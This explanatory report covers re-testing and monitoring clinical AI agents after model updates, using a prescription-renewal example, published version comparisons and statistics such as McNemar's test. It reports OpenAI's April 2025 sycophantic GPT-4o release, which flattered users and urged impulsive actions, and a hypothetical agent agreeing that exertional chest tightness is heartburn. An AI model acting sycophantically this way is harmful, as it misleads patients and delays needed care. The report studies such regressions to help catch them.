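# Testing and monitoring clinical AI agents after model updates

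## What a clinical AI agent is and what an update can change

A clinical AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out several steps of a clinical task. It may read a patient's record, question the patient, look something up in another system, and then draft or take an action. Health systems use these agents to draft visit notes and answer patients' messages, and in a few pilots, to renew prescriptions. The language model is usually a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that another company trained and rents out.

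Agents change after they enter service. An update is any change to the foundation model, prompt, retrieved documents, tools, thresholds or safeguards that can alter what the agent does. An update can improve an agent, break something that used to work, or do both. If a hospital tests its agent in March and the supplier replaces the model in June, someone has to check how much of the March evidence still applies.

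### From a request to an action

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the usual structure of an AI agent as a foundation model inside a loop of ordinary software. On each round, the software assembles the context, a text containing the standing instructions (the prompt), the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and a list of available tools. The model produces output text from that context. The software parses the output into an action, such as a database query or a message to the patient, carries it out, and adds the result to the context for the next round. The paper's notation for a round is S → Y → A → O → S′ (state, model output, action, observation, new state).

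A risk score is much simpler than an agent. The MELD score for liver disease uses a published formula to turn a few blood results into a number, and the same results give the same number until someone publishes a new formula. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) draws a similar contrast between conventional machine learning, which returns a predefined kind of output such as a class or a probability, and language models, which generate text that can vary with the prompt, the settings and the context. A tester can run a risk score over a table of past patients, but this works less well for an agent, because its input at step three depends on what it did at step two.

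A chatbot that only answers is closer to an agent, but a person still decides whether to act on its answers. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (Zhu, 2025) contrasts "reactive and stateless" language models with agents that plan and keep a memory. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study of 262 papers, gives three properties that matter for testing. An agent keeps state from step to step, it acts through tools, and the behaviour to judge is the whole sequence of steps, which the paper calls the trajectory.

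The boundary between agents and other software is not sharp in practice. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) gives a system full credit for planning only if it builds, compares or revises its own plans, and none if it follows a fixed workflow with simple branches. A renewal agent with a set order of steps would get no credit for planning, but it counts as an agent in this report because it calls tools and its output leads to a prescription. The set order makes it easier to test, though Mirto and colleagues point out that in such pipelines an early error passes undetected into every later stage.

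### Why the same request can end differently

Before anyone blames an update for a changed answer, they need to know how much the answers change with no update at all.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a raw score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

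The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more uneven when lowered and more even when raised. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate has a 64% chance at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. In a chat, a different draw may change only the wording, but in an agent the token may be part of a tool's name, so a single draw can determine whether the agent runs a routine lookup or hands the case to a human.

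Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the top-scoring token every time, but it doesn't guarantee repeatable outputs. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), explains that suppliers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size varies with the load on the server. The batch size slightly affects the arithmetic, and where two tokens nearly tie, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab engineered a fix that produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of an open model, Qwen3-8B, but reduced throughput by roughly 61.5%. A clinic that rents its model usually can't have this fix applied, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the hardware factors involved are often beyond the user's control.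 Some customers can't set the temperature either. *Model deprecations*, a page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that Claude 4.7 and later versions return an error for any non-default value.

An agent's answers can also vary because its data or tools change, rather than by chance. For example, a patient's record may have no recent potassium result on Monday, and when the result arrives on Tuesday, the agent should answer differently. A pharmacy database may also time out. A test that aims to isolate the effect of a new model therefore has to keep these conditions constant, which Hydari and Iqbal suggest doing with frozen contexts and recorded tool outputs.

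### The parts that can change, and who hears about it

Contracts differ, but the typical division of control looks like this.

| Part | Who usually controls it | Who is likely to hear of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Model supplier | The supplier's direct customer, often the agent's vendor; the clinic only if the vendor passes the news on |
| Serving: hardware, batching, routing, the supplier's own filters | Model supplier | Often nobody outside the supplier |
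| Prompt | Agent vendor, sometimes the clinic's IT team | Whoever edited it |
| Retrieved documents: renewal protocol, formulary, guidelines | Clinic committees, publishers of drug references | The document's owner, who may not know that an agent uses it |
| Tools: record system, laboratory feed, pharmacy network | The companies that run them | The clinic's IT department, through release notes |
| Safeguards and thresholds | Agent vendor and clinical lead | Both, if they keep a common log |
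| Record templates | Clinic informatics staff | Those staff and the clinicians who fill in the template |

The first row does not show that a clinic may get no direct notice when a model is retired. OpenAI, which supplies the GPT models, emails customers who are actively using a model before it retires that model. If a clinic bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor is the customer who gets the email.

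The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose informatics staff move allergies from a structured field into a paragraph of free text. They may see this as a change of format, but it also changes the agent's input, and is perhaps a bigger change than a new model version. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad list reporting formats among the local changes that can undermine an earlier evaluation. They also say that the accuracy and versioning of retrieved documents limit the quality of any answer that draws on them.

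### Announced updates, silent updates and drift

A clinic can plan for an announced update because it comes with a name and a date. A silent update is a change that a supplier makes without notice or a new version name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of an episode in August 2025, when three bugs affected Claude Sonnet 4 and routing errors reached up to 16% of requests. The bugs were accidental, but to a customer such an accident looks the same as a deliberate silent update, because the model behaves differently under the same name.

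Chishti and colleagues also report a case of their own, but it is much weaker evidence. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They think this suggests an unannounced change in infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary sampling could have produced the same result, and the web interface they used shows no fixed version identifier. They concede that a deployer who sees changed behaviour can't tell whether the cause is new weights, a new safety policy, a change in serving, or chance.

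Drift is a wider term that covers any change over time in an agent's inputs, behaviour or performance. Silent updates cause drift, and so do events inside the clinic, such as the laboratory replacing an analyser or a new cardiology service changing the mix of medicines that patients ask about. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad distinguish supplier changes from local changes because they may need different monitoring. For example, re-running last year's test cases can expose a change in the model but not a change in the clinic's patients, because the cases contain last year's patients. Few developers seem to have prepared for either kind of change. Mirto and colleagues report that *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, which covers 49 agents, finds drift detection almost always absent.

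### What version pinning fixes, and for how long

Version pinning means fixing the agent to one named model version until the deployer chooses to change it. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind an ID will stay the same for as long as the ID exists. This promise does not cover aliases, the short names that some customers use instead of IDs. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moved an alias to the newest version within a week of release. An agent that used an alias could therefore switch to a new foundation model without any action by the vendor or the clinic.

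Pinning prevents that, but the prompt, documents, tools, templates and patients can still change. Pinning alone would not have prevented the routing errors of August 2025.

A dated model version also expires. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, but it may move faster when safety or compliance requires it. Its August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. On September 30, 2026, it gave notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September 2025, will retire on November 30, after which requests to that model will fail. Cloud companies that resell the Claude models may set other dates. Most of the dated text models on the two companies' lists last between one and two and a half years, so a clinic that depends on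 a rented model should expect to have to replace it about that often.

Retiring a model also rules out rollback, the return to the earlier approved version. If a fault in the new model is found after that, the clinic can repair the agent, move it to another model or switch it off. This is the practical reason to compare the two models while both still run, as OpenAI advises its customers. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model available. An organisation that hosts an open model on its own machines is not bound by the supplier's retirement dates, but it takes on the work of running the model. OpenAI is also shutting down its own evaluation tools on November 30, 2026, eleven days before that GPT-5 version disappears, so a vendor that built its test suite there has to move the suite and replace the model at about the same time.

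### Ways of checking

Re-verification means testing the updated agent against the safety and performance claims that the clinic relied on for the earlier version. A one-time audit assesses one version on one date, even if the audit is repeated every year. Continuous monitoring is repeated measurement of the agent in use, with rules for when a result triggers action. A dashboard without such rules doesn't qualify. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is an attempt to make the agent fail, with simulated attackers or with difficult but ordinary users, such as a patient who badly wants an early refill.

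### A renewal agent, one request at a time

In a constructed example, simpler than the real pilots in Utah, a group of primary-care clinics runs an agent that handles 1,000 prescription-renewal requests a week. For each request, the agent can renew the prescription, ask the patient another question, or pass the case to a clinician. The clinics bought the agent from a vendor, which pinned it to one version of a supplier's foundation model. The supplier retires that version, and the vendor moves the agent to the replacement. The prompt, documents, tools and safeguards stay the same.

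One of the week's requests comes from a 61-year-old woman who wants another 90 days of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. She adds that she feels "a bit dizzy some mornings". Three weeks ago, a different clinic started her on spironolactone, which can raise potassium to a dangerous level when taken with lisinopril. The renewal protocol has hard stops, which are conditions under which the agent must not act and must pass the case to a clinician. Two apply to her, one for a new symptom and one for a new interacting drug, so a clinician should decide on this renewal.

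1. The software puts her message, the prompt and the renewal protocol into the context. All three are the same as before the update, but the new model may follow a long protocol more or less closely.
2. The model writes a call to the record system for her medication list. The tool has an option to include drugs from other clinics. If the old model habitually set that option and the new one leaves it out, spironolactone never enters the context, and every later step runs correctly on an incomplete list.
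3. The model may ask her a question. The old version followed up on the dizziness. The new one might ask only whether she has had "side effects", and she might well answer no.
4. The model fills in a short form: new symptom, yes or no; interacting drug, yes or no; decision. Whether "a bit dizzy some mornings" amounts to a symptom is a judgement, and two models can come down on different sides of it.
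5. A safeguard, a few lines of ordinary code, checks the form and blocks the renewal if it finds a "yes". The code hasn't changed. But if the new model writes "mild" where the old one wrote "yes", or puts the form inside an extra wrapper, the code may find nothing to block. Chishti and colleagues saw one Claude model add such wrappers when they compared versions on programming tasks.
6. The software sends the order to the pharmacy and files a note in the record. The note may be perfectly well written and still omit the drug that mattered.

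Mirto and colleagues construct a similar trace for a patient recovering from surgery, in which every component could pass its own tests while the trajectory as a whole is unsafe. The trace shows how this can happen, but not how often. For the renewal agent, if the new model wrongly renewed a prescription that the old one would have passed to a clinician in one of every 200 requests, five patients a week would receive a prescription that nobody had checked, yet the agent's overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. An update can also make the agent too cautious. If the new model escalated an extra 5% of requests, clinicians would have 50 more cases a week to review. With 60 days' notice, the old version would handle roughly 8,600 more requests before it was withdrawn, and the vendor could still run both models on each of them.

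## Comparisons of the same system before and after an update

The most direct way to find out what an update changed is to give the old and new versions the same questions and compare their answers. Researchers have done this since 2023 using exam questions, programming problems and patient data, though they have tested models more often than complete agents.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), covers models that are now several generations old. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight kinds of task, with the temperature at 0.1 to limit chance variation. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 wrote out the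 steps in March, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but its June answers averaged 3.9 characters, about enough for a bare "No". On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed the tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, argued that the results showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers had inferred. A model gets its capabilities mostly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which companies redo regularly. On the programming task, the June model had wrapped its code in extra text, and the first version of the paper scored that as a failure without checking the code inside. The later version includes a test with the extra text removed, in which GPT-4's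 score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The dispute over prime numbers is harder to settle. The first version of the paper tested the models on 500 numbers, all of them prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so a test using only primes would show a large drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites and still found a drop. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, which left in many numbers ending in 0 or 5. The March model could often identify those as composite. The measured size of a regression can depend heavily on which cases the tester picks.

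For a clinic, a change in format can do as much damage as a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues also told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the word. A safeguard that searches for "[yes]" will miss "[Yes]", as the renewal agent's safeguard could miss a form in a new wrapper. A line of code may fix a format fault, whereas lost ability may require a different model.

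The paper includes one early agent, a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions that need several facts. Its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% with GPT-4 but fell by almost nine percentage points with GPT-3.5. Some of GPT-4's gain again came from formatting. In one example, the March model found the right answer, but the surrounding software couldn't parse it and returned an error.

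### What an average can hide

GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4% in the June version, and 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was from right to wrong or from wrong to right, 8.2% of all questions became wrong and 4.0% became right. Some answers may have changed from one wrong option to another, so the share that went from right to wrong is between 4.2% and 8.2%.

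Some of the difference between a system's answers before and after an update is due to chance. Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between repeat runs, 2.8% of the answers changed with the March version and 7.0% with the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers differed, far more than between repeat runs of either one.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which is what this report calls a regression. Their rate is

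$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The denominator contains only the cases that the old version got right. Suppose the old renewal agent handles 950 of 1,000 requests correctly and the new one handles 960. The update might have fixed 30 cases and broken 20. Accuracy has gone up by one point, and the negative flip rate is 20 out of 950, or 2.1%.

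Sheng and Lu studied six updates of open models. On a set of 164 short programming problems, the five updates within a single model family each produced 10 to 17 negative flips among the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. They also tried to predict which cases would flip. The old model's uncertainty helped somewhat, but it did not fully account for the flips and helped less on harder tasks, so a vendor can't safely re-test only the cases that were difficult for the old version. No other signal worked best across all tasks and updates. The signals also require access to a model's internals, which suppliers of rented models don't give.

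A Swedish benchmark shows that a total score can rise while scores on the clinically important parts fall. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,665 questions, including two releases of Claude 3.5 under the same name, dated July and October 2024.

| Part of the benchmark | Questions | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated research questions (yes, no or maybe) | 1,000 | 33.10% | 50.30% |
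| Swedish exam for doctors | 535 | 83.74% | 85.98% |
| Emergency medicine | 464 | 94.61% | 90.73% |
| General medicine | 666 | 95.95% | 93.09% |
| Total | 2,665 | 69.68% | 75.20% |

The entire gain comes from the first row, which Moëll and colleagues call the least reliable part because many models lean towards "yes" or "maybe" and the set contains a disproportionate number of "yes" answers. On the other 1,665 questions, the October release got 25 fewer right, a decline that a clinic looking only at the total would have missed. It got 12 more right on the doctors' exam, but 18 fewer in emergency medicine and 19 fewer in general medicine.

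The losses are uncertain too. The paper describes its error margins as 95% intervals, but their size matches one standard error, so the real intervals are about twice as wide. At that width, the intervals for emergency medicine overlap. The scoring also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked its option label, such as "a)". Some of the October losses could again be due to formatting rather than wrong answers, and the totals don't show how many.

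### Watching a service week by week

Without two dated versions to compare, a tester must also work out when a system changed. Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, looked for changes that no supplier had announced. He gave three services the same 240 prompts every week for ten weeks and collected 7,200 answers. The prompts covered six areas, including factual questions, summaries, code and safety. Three trained raters scored answers for correctness from 0 to 5 without knowing which service had written them. Wiese registered the plan in advance, including the method for dating a change, which left him little room to search for a pattern afterwards.

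One service stayed level and one improved steadily. The third dropped in week 6 and was about 0.85 standard deviations down in week 7. Wiese says the study can't explain the drop because the suppliers publish no update logs. He doesn't name the services, so nobody can check the date of the drop against other reports.

The human scores are the reason to trust the main result. An automated judge served as a second measure. Its agreement with the human raters varied between 0.38 and 0.52 from week to week, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting each week for the judge's bias towards answers in a particular position raised agreement to between 0.59 and 0.68.

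The safety figures are less reliable. Wiese reports that the third service's rate of unsafe answers went from 1% to 3% and back to 1%. But the set had 40 safety prompts, so one unsafe answer in a week would make the rate 2.5%, and a weekly rate of 1% does not fit the design he describes.

### Newer models on medical questions

Updates often improve performance. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT's "GPT-4" setting 191 practice questions for the UK licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Correct answers rose from 168 to 179 when answer options were provided and from 130 to 156 when they weren't. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the second increase, which can't be right, because the test it used gives that value only when gains and losses are roughly equal. Still, the improvement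 may not be entirely due to the model, since the questions were public, web browsing was on, and each question got a single attempt.

*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* also found steady gains from ChatGPT-4 to 4o to 5, and the improvement from 4o to 5 was nearly uniform across topics. For Google's Gemini, however, scores by topic in the first version had almost no correlation with those in version 2.5 (R² = 0.002), so a clinic that had chosen the first version for its strength in epilepsy, for example, could not have assumed that version 2.5 would also be strong there. The developers of Hyperscribe, an agent that documents patient visits, also measured a gain after a model update.

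In *Performance stability despite iteration*, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) gave 600 questions from China's 2024 licensing exam to two generations each of DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and found no statistically significant change in accuracy for either. DeepSeek scored 92.0% with R1 and 91.0% with V3.2, while ChatGPT scored 87.2% with 4o and 89.3% with 5.2. Two senior clinicians rated the wrong answers and judged that between 59% and 66% of each version's errors could directly affect a patient's safety or treatment. DeepSeek made 31 such errors before the update and 32 after it, and ChatGPT made 50 and then 42. Wang and colleagues compared totals rather than results on each question, so we don't know how many questions the older version answered correctly and the newer one got wrong. DeepSeek's net loss of six correct answers, for example, could reflect six new errors, or thirty new errors and twenty-four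 corrections.

Results on guideline questions are also mixed. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested chatbots on the same 12 patient scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Microsoft's Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the answer closer to the guidelines and others took it further away. Twelve scenarios are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that later answers are not always better.

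All of these comparisons depend on the test staying the same. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, changed the scoring of some items in two releases and corrected the answer key for acute rheumatic fever in another. An unchanged model's score could therefore differ between releases. For the rheumatic fever item, the benchmark's maintainers rescored stored replies without having to run the models again, which is a good reason for a clinic to keep full answers as well as scores.

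Published reviews can group different versions of a model under one name. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care, Zhang (2026) points out that during the review period "GPT-4" covered several versions with materially different behaviour. A pooled accuracy figure for "GPT-4" may not describe any version that a clinic can use.

### Retraining a model that predicts high blood sugar

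Unlike the studies above, which used questions written for a test, *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) used about 11,300 patient-weeks of data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Its model is a logistic regression, which weighs a set of inputs to predict whether a week will be high-risk, defined as having more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL lasting at least three hours. This predictive model is not an agent. Like the MELD score, it gives the same output for the same inputs, so retraining accounts for every changed prediction.

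In one study, researchers split the patients into six groups by date and retrained the model as each new group arrived. Between one retraining and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions changed. These changes include corrections, so the figure is not a regression rate.

Without retraining, the model's average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.62, depending on how patients were grouped for the analysis. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random high-risk week above a random low-risk one, and 0.5 is chance. Retraining on all past data raised the average to 0.64 or 0.65, which is still weak. The gap in AUC between boys and girls narrowed from 0.11 to 0.08, but the gap between children of more and less educated caregivers widened from 0.07 to 0.10.

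Instability also differed between groups. Bilionis and colleagues called a participant's predictions unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped over the series. This was true for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, and 5.4% of those from lower-income households and 3.6% of the rest. Apart from age, these differences are small. They also report that retraining on only the newest data consistently widened the disparities between groups, but their table shows smaller gaps between girls and boys with that strategy than with retraining on all the data.

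### When another part changes, or the old version comes back

The same design works for other parts of an agent. *RAGFlip* (2026) kept the language model constant and replaced the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read. It used general-knowledge questions, not medical ones. On one set, each of three newer retrievers missed a relevant passage that the old one had found for roughly 2% of the questions. Most of these losses did not matter because the model had already been answering those questions wrongly. In 79 cases across the three retrievers, the model had answered correctly before the passage was lost, and 76 of those answers became wrong. A renewal agent could make the same kind of error if a better search tool missed one page of the protocol.

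Rollback should be compared separately because it can also lose correct results. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that grade search results, again outside medicine. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the grades that the older model had got right, while moving back lost 21.8% of those that the newer model had got right. Although a clinic that returns to its old version recovers what the update broke, it also loses improvements that staff may already rely on.

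In almost every model family, losses were much higher with one prompt than with the other. Published results for a model alone are therefore a poor substitute for comparing versions with the vendor's own prompt and tools.

### From a changed answer to a harmed patient

A before-and-after comparison can show that behaviour changed and, with an answer key, that some answers got worse, but it can't show whether anyone was harmed. None of the studies above traced an answer's effect on a patient. When clinicians rate an exam error as high-risk, they are judging what could happen if somebody acted on it. In practice, a safeguard may block the action, a pharmacist may query it, or the patient may ignore the advice. Finding harm requires tracing what the agent did in real cases and what happened next.

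On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which the company said 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

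OpenAI's test results before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the updated model. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the trial. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, since people often like being agreed with and can rate a more agreeable model higher as a result. Training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

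A man might write that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs, that he is sure it's heartburn, and that he wants something for it. Chest tightness on exertion can be a sign of heart disease, so a safe agent would question his explanation and refer him to a clinician. An overly agreeable agent might agree that it's heartburn and suggest an antacid, which would leave him more confident in a wrong diagnosis and less likely to seek help.

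Moëll and colleagues warn about this danger of a model agreeing with a patient's own suggestion. They add that the fault never appeared in OpenAI's API, which outside software uses to access its models. The fault would therefore have affected people who described their symptoms directly to ChatGPT, but not clinical agents built on the API.

An ordinary exam question would probably miss this kind of regression, because it lists the symptoms but not what the patient thinks is wrong, and both versions could answer it correctly. To catch the change, a tester would have to give each version the case twice, once with the symptoms alone and once with the man also saying he is certain it is heartburn.

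## The statistics of re-testing an agent whose answers vary

A tester gives the updated agent the heartburn case, and it refers the man to a clinician. One good answer proves little, because the agent may answer differently next time. If it fails this case in 10% of runs, a single run has a 10% chance of exposing the failure. With a failure probability $p$ and $n$ independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

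$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure happens in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of finding it, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. For a failure that happens in 1% of runs, reaching 95% takes 299. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times, which would have given them a 27% to 41% chance of catching a 10% failure. They leave open how many runs are enough. A clinic can use the formula to calculate the number once it decides how rare a failure it wants to be able to find.

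### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation in programming agents. It combined three models with two kinds of surrounding software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of a combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions. A renewal agent with a fixed order of steps may vary less, but its clinic would have to measure that.

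Small differences take many runs to detect, and halving the difference quadruples the number needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is on each case, which an average can hide. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If a case succeeded in $c$ of $m$ runs, its pass^k is

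$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

A renewal request that the agent handles correctly in eight of ten runs scores 100% on pass@5, which requires at least one success in five attempts, and 22% on pass^5, which requires five successes. One of the programming agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer, who can try again and keep the version that works, but it is of little use to a clinic, because nobody reruns a renewal until it comes out right.

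### Repeats are not new patients

Repeated runs of one case show how reliably the agent handles that patient, while new cases show how it handles the range of patients. Two agents might both fail 10% of the time, but one fails any patient in one run out of ten, while the other always fails the same tenth of patients, perhaps those whose other drugs came from a different clinic. A single pass through 1,000 cases would give roughly 100 failures for either agent. Running the same cases again would distinguish them, because the second agent would fail exactly the same ones.

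The difference matters for precision too. If a tester runs $m$ cases $k$ times each, and case $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right)$$

Extra runs of the same cases shrink only the second term in the brackets. The first term reflects differences between cases, and only adding cases will reduce its effect. For the agent that always fails the same patients, the second term is zero, so extra runs don't make the estimate more precise.

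*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) examines this problem in an experiment with 27 independent attempts to improve the software around a model. The smallest change the experiment could detect was about 6.5 points on its scale. Unlimited repeats would have lowered this to about 5.9 points under one assumption about the noise and about 2.1 under another, so the value of repeats depends on how noisy the individual runs are.

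Counting repeated runs as new cases makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose an update breaks four cases and repairs one. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this bad for the update if the two versions were equally good, is 0.19, so chance is a reasonable explanation. If the tester then runs every case ten times at a temperature so low that the answers never change, the counts become 40 and 10 and the p-value falls to about 0.00001, although the tester has learned nothing about any other patient.

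Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) warn against this mistake in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They average each case's runs into one score per version and compare the versions case by case. To get a p-value, they swap the two versions' scores at random within each case, repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled data show a drop at least as large as the observed one.

### What 300 clean cases can rule out

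Suppose the agent handles 300 independent cases without one unsafe renewal. If the true rate of unsafe renewals is $\pi$, a clean result has probability $(1-\pi)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit, $\pi_u$, is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% probability. For $n$ cases,

$$(1-\pi_u)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small drug trials and cautions against calling a treatment harmless because no harm occurred in a small trial. For 300 cases the limit is 0.99%, so at 1,000 requests a week the clinics could have nearly ten unsafe renewals weekly. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, they would need 2,995 clean cases. The limit is roughly $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical statisticians call this approximation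 the rule of three.

A single unsafe renewal in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the unsafe renewal rate to about 1.6%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 4,700 cases in total, with no further failures.

The upper limit also assumes that the cases are independent. If someone wrote the 300 requests by changing names and doses in ten templates, they may provide little more information than ten cases, and ten clean cases give an upper limit of 26%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked when a count is zero. If the graders, whether clinicians or an automated judge, notice only 80% of unsafe renewals, the limit for 300 clean cases rises from 0.99% to 1.24%.

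A clinic that can't assemble 3,000 cases can focus on the dangerous ones. Suppose 10% of its requests trigger a hard stop. If the agent correctly escalates every request in a representative sample of 300 of these, its failure rate on them is at most about 1%, or about 1 in 1,000 of all requests. This test doesn't measure unsafe renewals that no hard stop covers.

### Forty cases broken, thirty repaired

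Most re-testing compares two versions on the same cases. In this constructed example, the old renewal agent was right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 940.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 910 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 70 cases where the versions differ. If the update made no overall difference, each of those cases would be equally likely to be a break or a repair, like a coin toss. With $b$ breaks and $c$ repairs, the test statistic is

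$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{40-30}{\sqrt{70}}\approx 1.20$$

which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.23. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the test finds no significant difference.

An exact version of the test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities, gives a p-value of 0.28. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across thousands of small-sample scenarios and advised against the exact one because it is too conservative. A conservative test is slow to report a difference, so in safety testing it is more likely to let regressions through. Kübler and colleagues use an exact test but make it one-sided, counting only evidence that the updated agent is worse. Here that gives a p-value of 0.14, and neither exact result changes the conclusion.

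The p-value doesn't show how large the loss could be, so the tester also needs an interval. With $N$ cases, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$SE=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}\approx 0.84\text{ points}$$

The observed change is −1.0 point, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval from about −2.6 to +0.6 points. If the tester treated the two scores as unpaired, as though they came from different patients, the interval would run from −3.0 to +1.0. This is a good reason to keep the result of every case, not just the totals.

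### Why "no significant difference" is not "no worse"

The result of McNemar's test was consistent with no change, but also with a loss of 2.6 points, which would mean 26 more wrong decisions a week at these clinics.

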